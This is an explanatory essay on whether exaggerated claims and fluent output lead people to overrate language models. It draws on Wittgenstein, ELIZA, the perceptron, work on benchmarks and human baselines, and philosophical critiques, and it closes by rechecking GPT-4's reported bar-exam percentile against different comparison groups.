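# AI bewitchment: do exaggerated claims about language models distort beliefs about human-level performance?

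## What AI bewitchment means and what would show it

"AI bewitchment" is a rarely used term for a common worry about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The worry is that inflated claims about these programs, together with their fluent output, lead people to credit them with understanding or human-level ability that nobody has shown them to have. Researchers can measure part of this by asking people how well they think a program does a task, then testing how well it does. Another part concerns what understanding is, which no test score will settle. The two parts are easy to confuse, and the history of the word "bewitchment" makes them easier to confuse.

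### From Wittgenstein to chatbots

The term "bewitchment" comes from section 109 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, which describes philosophy as a fight against the bewitchment (*Verhexung*) of our understanding by language. He had philosophers in mind. Alexander Stern, writing in Commonweal in April 2026, gives a typical case in which a noun such as "meaning" or "number" leads us to look for a thing it names, when the word may have a quite different use. Wittgenstein's cure, in the same section, is to arrange what we already know about how we use words rather than look for new facts. Bewitchment in this original sense doesn't involve anyone selling something or lying.

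*The bewitching AI* (Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario, 2025) applies the word "bewitchment" to what happens in conversations with chatbots. The model keeps to the statistical patterns of language, while the person follows a familiar conversational routine out of habit and comes away with the impression that the machine understood. The paper does not analyse publicity.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) extend the term to hype in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They use the phrase "so-called AI-bewitchment" twice. They first use it for what happens in dialogue, citing Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario. At the end of the paper, they use it for exaggerated accounts of what models can do, which feed a popular misconception that models match or beat people. There they cite Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane's 2023 article *How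 AI can distort human beliefs*. The wider sense of the term therefore combines a Wittgensteinian point about conversation with a separate argument about hype.

The phrase "AI bewitchment" is not widely used. The institutional record of the 2025 paper lists ten citations in the Scopus database, and Beran remarks in *Alone Together* that responses to language models which draw specifically on Wittgenstein are "not that numerous (yet)". But the worry is widespread under other names. In the wide sense, AI bewitchment occurs when claims about a model, or the model's fluent language, lead someone to credit the model with understanding or human-level ability that the evidence doesn't support. Here, a capability claim is a public statement that a model can do a task, or does it as well as people do. Overclaiming is stating more about a model's abilities than the evidence supports, and underclaiming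 is stating less.

### The perceptron, ELIZA and wishful naming

Both routes to the error, publicity and fluent output, are much older than today's chatbots.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory under a US Navy contract. In July 1958 the Navy's research office announced in its Digital Computer Newsletter (1958) that Rosenblatt had "demonstrated and proven" the concept of a system that perceives and identifies its surroundings without human training. The newsletter added that the pilot machine was about a year from completion. At the time, the perceptron existed only as a simulation on an IBM 704 computer. That summer Rosenblatt (1958) introduced it in the laboratory's own magazine as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". The New York Times headline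 on 13 July was "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes that headline and describes the hardware as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* reports that the program had learned to recognise simple patterns. It also quotes Rosenblatt as saying that one could build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be "conscious of their existence".

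The inventor and his funder had already made the large claim, and the headline writers added little to it. This is a very clear case of overclaiming, but it is very weak evidence of what the public believed, because none of these accounts includes a measurement of how readers interpreted the news.

ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, is nearly the reverse case. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedia article by a linguist and severe critic of the field, describes how it worked. Some rules swapped first- and second-person pronouns and added a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you?" Other rules responded to keywords, so a sentence containing "everybody" could draw the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" In the best-known version, the program played a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a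 patient's statements into questions and so needs almost no knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program was responding mechanically. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and professional psychologists talked excitedly about using it to widen access to therapy.

The ELIZA effect, named after this episode, is the tendency to attribute understanding, thinking or other kinds of cognition to a computer system that produces flexible and fluent language. It matters here because it can occur without exaggerated claims; Weizenbaum was astonished by the reaction and became a lifelong critic of AI. But the anecdotes are weak evidence. A person may want to keep a diary private without believing that it understands her, and a psychologist may think a program is useful while knowing that it matches keywords.

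A third source of trouble is the names that researchers choose. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that people in his field named programs after the abilities they were meant to have, a habit that can be called wishful naming. A routine that looks up keywords performs the same operations whether its programmer labels it MATCH or UNDERSTAND, but the second label invites everyone who reads the code, including the programmer, to assume what the research was supposed to establish. Bender makes a similar charge against the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. She says it was a marketing term from the start. That seems a little harsh on the proposal, which openly presented as a conjecture the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, though the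 name is now much better known than that qualification. Wishful wording can also appear in the product. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a recent complaint about the vocabulary of AI, points to chatbots that address their users in the first person, which makes it easy to imagine that they have a personality.

Some people who believed exaggerated claims about AI did find out that the claims were exaggerated. Bender recounts that early researchers promised too much, and that governments cut funding after official reviews in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973 found lacklustre results despite the enthusiasm. Researchers call such periods AI winters. Unlike newspaper readers, funders had a record of what was promised and could compare it with the results.

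### Language models, benchmarks and human baselines

A language model is a neural network trained to estimate the probability of the next token given the tokens before it. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a combination of words. GPT-5's tokenizer splits "Anthropomorphism" into "Anth", "rop", "om" and "orphism". The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' successive probabilities. Suppose a model gives "cold" a probability of 0.2 after "a glass of", and "water" a probability of 0.5 after "a glass of cold". The probability of "cold water" after "a glass of" is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. To write, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At the lowest temperature the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks less likely ones. Developers also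 adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers. Knowing how a model produces text doesn't settle what it can do. A model that predicts the next word might complete a sum correctly because it has learned to compute sums, or because the same sum was in its training text.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Good practice is to score a model on items that its developers kept out of the training data. If test questions or answers do get in, which researchers call contamination, the score may reflect memory. Even without contamination, a score covers only the items on the test. Bender objects that claims about "capabilities" extrapolate from performance on finite sets of questions, and that developers have promoted the size or variety of a benchmark as a stand-in for generality. Construct validity is the question of whether a test measures the ability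 it is said to measure. Leivada and colleagues illustrate the problem with diners who grimace at an oversalted dish. If the cook varies only the salt, grimaces will track salt very well, but a grimace doesn't prove that a dish is too salty, because too much oregano would also cause one. Similarly, benchmark scores can track the intended ability only because the test's designers left out everything else that could affect them.

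A human baseline is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. Alan Turing built a kind of baseline into his 1950 imitation game, where an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to tell which is which. As Bender recounts it, Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when one player is a computer as when the players are a man and a woman. The error rate with two human players is the baseline the machine has to reach.

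"Human-level" has no meaning until someone names the people, the task and the conditions. For example, a model might score 80% on a translation exam where professional translators score 92%, language students 74%, and the same students with a dictionary and an extra hour 83%. The model is then well below the professionals, above the unaided students and slightly below the students with help, and each group could be used to define human level. Leivada and colleagues discuss a real case, a comprehension test on which people had beaten models. When another group repeated it and stopped people from rereading the material, human accuracy fell and the gap closed. Leivada, who co-wrote the original study, and her colleagues think the change may favour the models unfairly, because models do not share the limits of human memory. One could reply that it is also worth knowing how well people understand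 a sentence after reading it once. Both versions of the test give a human baseline, so a reader who sees "matches humans" in a headline cannot tell which one the model matched.

### Putting a number on a distorted belief

To speak of a belief as distorted, one needs something for it to be distorted from. Fix a set of tasks. Let *p* be the model's measured success rate on them, and *b* the success rate that some person believes it has. The distortion of that person's belief is

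*d* = *b* − *p*

and it is positive when the person overrates the model, negative when the person underrates it.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions about tax returns correctly, so *p* = 0.60. Ana thinks it would get 90 right and Ben thinks 35, so Ana's distortion is +0.30 and Ben's is −0.25. The average of the two is +0.025, and someone who saw only that figure could conclude that the public judges the model almost exactly right. But Ana files a return that nobody has checked, and Ben pays for help he may not need. The average size of their errors, ignoring the signs, is 0.275, which is eleven times as large. Any study that reports a mean belief close to the truth should therefore also report the spread.

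Beliefs about *human-level* performance also depend on beliefs about how well people perform, which can be wrong too. Suppose that human test-takers get 55 of the 100 tax questions right and the model gets 60, while Ana believes that the people get 80 and the model gets 90. Her error about the model's lead is her error about the model minus her error about the people, 30 − 25 = 5 points, so she is nearly right about the comparison despite being badly wrong about both scores. Ben might guess the human score at 50, which is close, and still wrongly conclude that the model is behind. A survey that asks only whether AI is better than people at some task cannot separate errors about the model from errors about people.

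*p* is measured on a finite number of questions, so it has a margin of error. If a model scores 60 on a test of 100 questions, the usual 95% margin is about ten points either way, and a measured distortion of five points may be due to chance. *p* also applies only to a particular model on a particular date. Someone who correctly believed in spring that a model succeeds 40% of the time, and hasn't thought about it since, underrates it by 35 points if the autumn version succeeds 75% of the time. This kind of error can occur without anyone making a false claim, and it is probably one of the more common kinds because models have improved so quickly.

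The formula cannot be used to judge whether a model *understands* tax law, because there is no agreed success rate for understanding to substitute for *p*. A survey can count the people who think chatbots understand them, but calling those people mistaken requires a philosophical argument about what understanding is.

### Three claims, and what bears on each

The complaint that hype bewitches the public contains three separate claims:

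1. Capability claims go beyond the evidence.
2. People's beliefs about what models can do are wrong.
3. The inflated claims cause the wrong beliefs.

Either of the first two can be true without the other. Companies might exaggerate to a public that discounts everything they say. Or every press release might be accurate while people misjudge the models because of the ELIZA effect, or because they haven't checked recently what the models can do.

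Checking a claim for exaggeration means looking at the test behind it, including which people and task it involved, under what conditions, and whether the questions had leaked into the training data. If the original claim lacked a comparison with people, side-by-side tests of models and people can supply one. Public opinion is irrelevant at this stage. The same check applies to dismissive claims, which can fail through anthropocentric bias. This is the habit of denying that a model has an ability because it doesn't show it the way humans do, or because it misses a standard that people would miss too. Leivada and colleagues are sceptics, but they think Noam Chomsky and his co-authors went too far in 2023 when they wrote that programs like ChatGPT cannot tell possible from impossible language.

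To tell whether beliefs are wrong, one has to measure both *b* and *p* for the same tasks at roughly the same date. Opinion surveys usually measure only *b*. If 40% of respondents say that AI can diagnose illness better than a doctor, one can't check that belief until someone specifies which illnesses, which doctors and which model. Experts' forecasts are more useful here because one can eventually compare a dated forecast with the outcome. When forecasters give probabilities, one can also check their calibration, which is how well their confidence matches their accuracy. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions they make with 80% confidence should come true.

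The causal claim is the hardest to establish. Studies that follow a statement from a laboratory's announcement into the news can show that people had the chance to read it. They can't show that it changed anyone's mind, and a finding that keen readers of technology news overrate models would not show it either, since enthusiasts may seek out the news. An experiment gets round this by assigning people at random to read an inflated or a sober description of the same model. Since *p* is the same for both groups, it cancels:

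(*b*₁ − *p*) − (*b*₂ − *p*) = *b*₁ − *b*₂

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the two groups' average beliefs. So an experimenter can measure how far the inflated description moved people without testing the model at all. Whether it moved them away from the truth is another matter, and for that *p* is indispensable: a glowing description given to people like Ben might leave them better informed. The experimenter also has to keep the description apart from the model's own fluency, by varying one while holding the other fixed, because philosophers have argued that fluent output can mislead people with no publicity to help it.

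## Philosophical arguments that fluent machines mislead us

Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario build their account of how chatbots bewitch people on Wittgenstein's view that understanding shows itself in what people publicly do with words, so an observer can judge it without looking into a mind or a computer. That is convenient with language models, whose inner workings are hard to read. Their argument has four steps:

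1. People who communicate do more than use words in regular patterns. They hold their reference points constant, by agreeing both in how they define words and in the judgements they make with them.
2. Language models lack the constancy to track negations and contradictions through a dialogue, so they lose the reference points.
3. In stereotyped exchanges, where a model seems to know what the talk is about, people automatically assume that it understands until something proves otherwise.
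4. As models get better at stereotyped exchanges, the illusion of understanding deepens.

The phrase about agreeing in judgements comes from section 242 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein compares language with measuring. Two surveyors may define a metre in the same way, but if they keep getting different lengths for the same fence, they can't use metres to tell each other how long things are.

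An invented conversation shows how a chatbot could lose a reference point. Ines tells a chatbot that she has asked six friends to dinner on Saturday and that Marta is not coming. The chatbot replies that it will plan for five. After they discuss the fish, the wine and a playlist, Ines asks for a seating plan, and the chatbot puts Marta by the window. When Ines objects, it apologises and removes Marta, but three messages later it suggests a dessert that Marta would like. The regularity is that each reply is the sort of thing a helpful planner would say at that point. But "the guests" no longer refers to the people Ines said were coming. She probably treats the seating plan as a slip, as she would with a forgetful friend, because she has assumed since the first reply that the chatbot knew who was coming.

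### Do people meet the standard, and do models fail it?

A forgetful friend might have seated Marta too, so it matters how constant human conversation is. Beran, also writing as a Wittgensteinian, often found his conversations with ChatGPT about music unsatisfactory, but he doesn't conclude that human conversation avoids the problem. When two people discuss what a piece of music does to them, part of what each means can be almost private, and they overcome this by trusting and reaching out to each other. If that is right, people often communicate without fully shared reference points, and the difference between a friend and a chatbot may have more to do with trust than with constancy.

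*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes an account on which "illusion" is the wrong word. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that communication consists of choosing something to convey, choosing how to express it, and someone's understanding the result as an utterance. It is complete when the receiver understands it that way, whatever went on inside the sender. Elena Esposito has extended this to algorithms. If a person interprets an output and acts on it or replies, the algorithm has taken part in communication without having meant anything. On this account, Ines and the chatbot did communicate, but she could still be badly wrong about how well it would remember what she told it, and that mistake spoils the dinner.

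The idea that people credit machines with understanding by default has decent support. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) describe anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to technology, as an automatic and unconscious response that occurs even in technical experts. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common and becoming more so in work on language models. Word counts are an imperfect guide to belief, however, because a researcher who writes that a model "knows" a fact may mean only that the model reliably produces it.

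The claim that models can't track negation and contradiction is the easiest to test, and it has a long history. Quanta Magazine (2023) reported that some older specialist models filtered out "stop words" such as "the" for efficiency, and removed "not" and "never" along with them. Such a program couldn't distinguish "Marta is coming" from "Marta is not coming". Modern chatbots receive every word, so that explanation doesn't apply to them. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) traced one paper's claim that language models ignore negation to a test set whose writers had deliberately looked for examples that a particular system got wrong. Including only failures guarantees a low score, which is little evidence of how the system handles negation in general.

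Models of 2025 and 2026 are still inconsistent. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes systems that answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with an equivalent one. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on simple arithmetic problems when the problems included irrelevant details. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

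But Mitchell also reports that large AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing mathematical problems. Proofs at that level often start by assuming the opposite of the claim and reason from that assumption for a page or more until they reach a contradiction. A system that regularly lost track of a "not" would complete few of them. Dialogues differ from proofs, though, because a speaker can change the assumptions partway through by adding new information.

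So the constancy premise is too strong as stated. Today's models do sometimes lose a reference point, but so do people, and the argument requires a difference in kind or at least a large one in degree. A fair test would plant negations and corrections early in long conversations, ask questions that depend on them fifty messages later, and score people and models on the same conversations. If the models lost track of Marta more often than the people did, this part of the argument would have quantitative support.

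### Could any observation count against the thesis?

Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario conclude that improvement "can only deepen the illusion". Any result seems to support this conclusion, because a chatbot that seats Marta has shown that it doesn't understand, while one that never seats her has become a better imitation and leaves Ines more bewitched.

How one can answer the argument depends on whether its premise about constancy is a claim about what models do or about what kind of thing they are. If it is about what models do, it can be false. A model that kept track of corrections as well as people do, in odd conversations as well as stereotyped ones, would have the constancy that the argument says models lack. At least those authors who hold that understanding consists in public practice would then have no ground for calling the model's understanding illusory. On this reading, the argument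 also predicts that improvement should show up mainly in stereotyped exchanges, so the gap between those and unfamiliar ones should stay open. If the premise is instead about what kind of thing a model is, statistical tracking never counts as constancy, however well it works. No test could then refute the premise, but it also wouldn't help Ines decide whether to trust the seating plan.

Fenoglio defends a related thesis that can't be tested. He argues that making an assertion means taking on a commitment, so that others can challenge the speaker and the speaker bears the consequences of being wrong. This requires a place in a practice of mutual accountability, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a place. He considers research suggesting that models can sometimes describe their own tendencies and internal states, but replies that "no behavioral evidence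 can satisfy a positional criterion", and says this is by design. That is a respectable philosophical position, but because his conditions hold "independently of capability", we can't use them to show that anyone has overestimated a capability.

*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* takes a middle course on John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese gives sensible replies by following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. According to the paper, the story persuades because it leaves out most of what ordinary conversation involves, such as keeping track of context over time. If a system could sustain that kind of conversation without restriction, this wouldn't prove that it understands, but it would make it harder to dismiss in advance as a mere shuffler of symbols. That seems right, since evidence can shift a verdict on understanding without settling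 it, and a theory that allows no such shift is no longer about the machine's behaviour.

The claim that the illusion grows also has a measurable version. Suppose a model's success rate on some set of tasks rises from 50% to 80% between two versions, while users' average estimate of it rises from 70% to 85%. Their overestimate has shrunk from 20 points to 5. It would grow only if their estimate rose by more than the success rate. That may happen for some tasks, but it doesn't follow from anything in Wittgenstein.

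### Errors from a source that seems to know

Kidd and Birhane argue in a 2023 *Science* article that when developers exaggerate what a model can do, people regard it as more knowledgeable. People form firmer beliefs from sources they regard as knowledgeable, so false information they get from the model is harder to correct later. Users thus end up with false beliefs about both the model and the subject they asked about.

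Experiments support several links in this chain. Kidd and Birhane cite work from 2001 in which young children learned better from someone who claimed to know the subject than from someone who didn't, and a 1944 experiment in which people saw intentions in the movements of simple geometric shapes. They also cite a 2022 study in which repetition strengthened belief in false statements, even ones that contradicted what people already knew. Studies of curiosity they draw on found that people are most open to new information while they are uncertain and give later evidence less weight once they have an answer.

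None of those experiments involved a chatbot. It is a fairly natural inference that adults treat a chatbot as the children treated a confident teacher. Kidd and Birhane also argue that developers' claims about a system can affect how much its faulty outputs distort people's beliefs. This is their most important point for AI bewitchment, but they present it as a consequence of the psychology and cite no study that varied the claims. They also call it a "popular misconception" that models exceed human-level reasoning, without citing a survey that shows the belief is popular. They seem to have known the data were missing, because they ask auditors to start measuring how knowledgeable users think these systems are and how much they trust the outputs. Later experiments on how confident or fluent wording affects people's trust in models supply some of the evidence that the 2023 article lacked.

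Their case also depends on the models being wrong fairly often. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and people accept 60% of its answers whether right or wrong. They form 540 true beliefs and 60 false ones. If glowing publicity raises acceptance to 80%, they form 720 true beliefs and 80 false ones. The publicity has caused 180 extra true beliefs and 20 extra false ones, though Kidd and Birhane would rightly point out that the false ones may stick and spread. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on what the questions were about. For drug doses the harm might be far greater, and the ratio of true to false beliefs changes with every new model.

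Kidd and Birhane reject human error rates as a baseline for judging AI. They argue that people say "I think", hesitate and correct themselves, whereas models produce confident answers with no representation of uncertainty and no ability to communicate that they lack one. The point about hesitation is good, since an error that comes with a warning does less harm. But the claim that models have no representation of uncertainty is too strong. Fenoglio, who is not an enthusiast for machine minds, cites research in which models show some ability to estimate their own knowledge. A milder form of the practical worry still applies, since Mitchell, writing in The Yale Review, lists poor judgement about when to be confident among the faults of current systems.

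### Incomplete language and plausible words

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that exaggerated claims about language models seem reasonable because of two hidden assumptions about language. Language completeness is the assumption that a language is a complete, stable thing that someone could extract and reproduce. Data completeness is the assumption that the training data contain all of its essential characteristics. They reject both because they hold an "enactive" view, on which language is something people do together, with gestures, tone, pauses and things left unsaid. On this view, language requires a body, participation with others, and what they call precariousness, meaning that something is at stake for the speaker, as it is for a job applicant choosing her words. They argue that a language model has none of these.

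Birhane and McGann's example of high stakes is "algospeak", the coded vocabulary that people use to get past automated moderation, such as writing "unalive" for "kill". Someone who picks the wrong word may lose an audience or an income. They also argue that the simplest real language looks more like the exchanges between a parent and a baby who can't yet speak, and that grammatical sentences without a body or a partner aren't a simple case of it. This reverses the order of difficulty an engineer might assume, in which typed sentences are a simple first stage and bodies and social life come later.

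If Birhane and McGann are right, someone who says that a model has mastered human language has misdescribed both the model and the language. But many capability claims need neither assumption. A company that says its model translates German contracts as accurately as professional translators assumes that its test contracts are typical of the rest. The claim could be true even if language is never complete and most of it never reaches a data set. Missing data does matter when it affects the task, and Birhane and McGann point to the poor quality of multilingual models in less favoured languages. Researchers can measure that shortfall without settling what language is.

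They compare language models to an Airbus, whose engineers weren't trying to explain how hummingbirds fly. The comparison is apt, but it helps their opponents equally, because an Airbus is a poor way to learn about hummingbirds but still flies and carries people across oceans.

More recently, Walter Quattrociocchi and two colleagues coined the name "epistemia" for a condition in which readers rely on a text's plausibility instead of checking whether it is true, and so feel that they know something without having judged it. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. The doctor's explanations sound right, but a patient who learned where they came from would feel that something essential was missing.

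Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give the technical version of the argument in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph, where the nodes are tokens and the model's next-token probabilities govern each move. They argue that nothing in this procedure separates true continuations from false ones, and that a larger model only refines the probabilities. They also list seven points where human and machine judgement differ, including contact with the world, causal reasoning and awareness of one's own errors.

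Describing a language model as walking on a graph is accurate for sampling, but it leaves out how the model arrives at the probabilities, which is the part in dispute. When asked for 17 × 24, a model that has learned to multiply puts almost all the probability on 408, while a model that hasn't spreads it over many plausible three-digit numbers. The description fits both models, and it could also be applied to a mathematician typing a proof.

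The magazine's stronger claim, that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place", can be investigated. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) examines how a model's internal activity changes when it encounters language that cannot coherently be the case. As the title indicates, this activity distinguishes what is false from what is impossible. That is evidence against the view that models register only which words go together. It isn't decisive, because researchers can sometimes find a pattern in a network that the network hardly uses.

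In an experiment, Quattrociocchi and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and give reasons. The models often reached similar ratings to the people, but their justifications reflected patterns of language, whereas the people referred to outside facts, earlier events and experience. This shows a difference in the reasons given, but it is weaker evidence about what produced the ratings, since people can also give tidy reasons for judgements they reached in some other way. In his summary of the work, printed in Scientific American, Quattrociocchi says models can "often match human responses" for quite different reasons. He therefore concedes human-level performance on some of the tasks while denying human-like judgement.

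The best part of the epistemia argument is that a chatbot returns one fluent answer, while a search engine returns a list of documents that the user has to compare. A person using a chatbot can skip the comparison without noticing that there was one to make. This point doesn't depend on any theory of what models lack. Researchers could measure how often people skip the comparison and how often the unchecked answer is wrong.

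### Human-like and human-level

All of these arguments try to show that models lack something people have when they use language, but none shows that models therefore do worse on a given task. Durt and Krämer distinguish what models lack from how well they perform. They describe the practical success of language models as astonishing and treat it as a reason to reopen questions about meaning and communication. The answers to those questions would not change how well the models perform.

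In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" is the relation between language and something outside it. But on that definition, a translation program could build a rich internal model of the world from text, consult it for every sentence, and still count as working without meaning. The argument therefore implies nothing about how good the translations are. Bowman notes that later papers cited it as if it had revealed a flaw in how particular models perform. One cited it to motivate a new technique that also trains on form alone, and so could not fix the problem Bender and Koller described.

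In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a related mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, which is treating any difference from the human way of solving a problem as evidence that the solution isn't general. In their example, a program that looks up memorised sums isn't competent at addition, because it fails on sums it hasn't stored, but a program that has learned a general method is competent even if no person adds that way.

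One could object that human thought is the only proper yardstick for language models, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but they deny that it must end there. If the definition of an ability includes the biological machinery that carries it out in people, then no silicon computer could have the ability, and no experiment is needed to show this. This doesn't refute Birhane and McGann, who have reasons for thinking that a body matters to language, but it does mean that their conclusion rests more on a definition than on evidence of models failing.

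### Underclaiming and unfair tests

Bowman found that researchers trying to correct hype often overcorrected. In one of his examples, Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically altered the passages in a reading test in 2017, in a way that fooled programs but not people. The best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 on F1, which measures how much the given answer overlaps with the right one, with 100 as a perfect score. By 2019, a newer model scored 89 on the ordinary test and 69 on the altered one, compared with the older system's 39. Yet in 2020 an award-winning paper still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

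He then sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference to check how old the criticised models tend to be. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On a small set of commonsense puzzles, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could easily have used instead, got 96% right. A reader of this literature in 2021 would have seen successes reported for the newest systems alongside failures of much older ones, and wondered whether to believe the successes. The same delay is more misleading now that companies release improved models every few months.

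Bowman argues that underclaiming carries risks. Suppose a firm uses a language model to screen job applicants and sees that it reads CVs well. If researchers say the model doesn't understand language, the firm has a reason to ignore them, and it may then also ignore their correct warnings that the model is biased by race or sex. Underclaiming also leaves everyone less prepared for systems that do approach human performance. Bowman grants that hype is real, harmful and probably worst in company publicity and the press, so his argument doesn't show that researchers' underclaims are as common or influential as companies' overclaims.

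Comparisons can also go wrong when the model is up to date. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is what it could do under ideal conditions. A student might perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily suspect a language model of performing well without competence, but seldom consider that it may have performed badly despite having it. They call this neglect auxiliary oversight.

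One of their cases concerns sentences with nested clauses, in which a verb must agree with a distant noun. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at this. The scores were accurate, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

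Too little computation can also hide an ability. Researchers gave an experimental model a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because the blank "were too big". After a few rounds of internal processing, the model favoured "jars", which is wrong, but with more rounds it switched to "glow sticks". Other researchers found that a model could contain a general method for a kind of clock arithmetic while leftover memorised answers still interfered with it.

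*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a matching bias about people that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability. A critic shows this bias if they count every grammatical slip by a model as proof of incompetence but put every slip by a person down to tiredness.

A determined defender of models could use auxiliary factors to explain away any failure, much as a determined sceptic can explain away any success as imitation. Millière and Rathkopf require that the factor demonstrably lower performance and that it be separate from the ability in question, but people can disagree about what is separate. Models do well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that they do worse when the alphabet is scrambled. Taylor Webb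 and colleagues, who had reported the original success, replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do unreliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If the scores recover once a model has the tool, counting was the obstacle, and it would be wrong to say that the model can't reason by analogy. But someone who uses the model without the tool will still get wrong answers, and a claim about how well it performs for that person should count them.

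## Headline claims of human-level performance, rechecked

The announcement that GPT-4 beat about 90% of bar exam candidates is among the most thoroughly rechecked claims of human-level performance. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4, but the case still shows how much such a comparison depends on which people the model is compared with.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in about the top 10% of test-takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written papers. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, a total of 298. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a total of 297, above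 even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so interpreting it requires knowing the group. The exam's administrators don't publish percentiles. OpenAI's technical report cited sources for GPT-4's percentiles on other exams but not for this one. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) investigates the source. The researchers who ran the simulated exam said in a footnote that they used a chart from a recent sitting. The best-known percentile charts come from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for its own, similar exam. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

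But most people who take the bar exam in February are trying again after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters, and repeaters score much lower than first-time takers. On the July percentile chart, GPT-4's score drops to about the 68th percentile.

Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeaters, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's rank among first-timers. Their average score is about 287.6. He assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and worked out its standard deviation, a measure of spread, from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate:

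*σ* = (*x* − *μ*) / *z*

Here *x* is the pass mark, *μ* is the average, and *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with the failing share of candidates below it. The percentiles he reports imply a *σ* of about 35 points. GPT-4's score was therefore (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations above the average, and about 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.

Martínez estimates that 31% of those first-time test-takers scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 first-timers, that leaves 69 who passed. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, including the 31 who failed, so it outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, which puts it at the 45th percentile of that group. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its tables list that figure for a score of 300.

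The same GPT-4 scores produce these percentiles:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | about 95 | about 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-timers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

Each row can be accurate for its own group, but someone who reads "top 10% of test-takers" will probably picture a typical candidate, or even a lawyer. Anyone who pictured lawyers would have overrated GPT-4 by about 45 percentile points, and by more on the written papers, which look more like legal work. OpenAI described its percentile estimates as conservative, but this one matches the most flattering of the four groups. That needn't have been deliberate, since the February chart may just have been the first one someone found.

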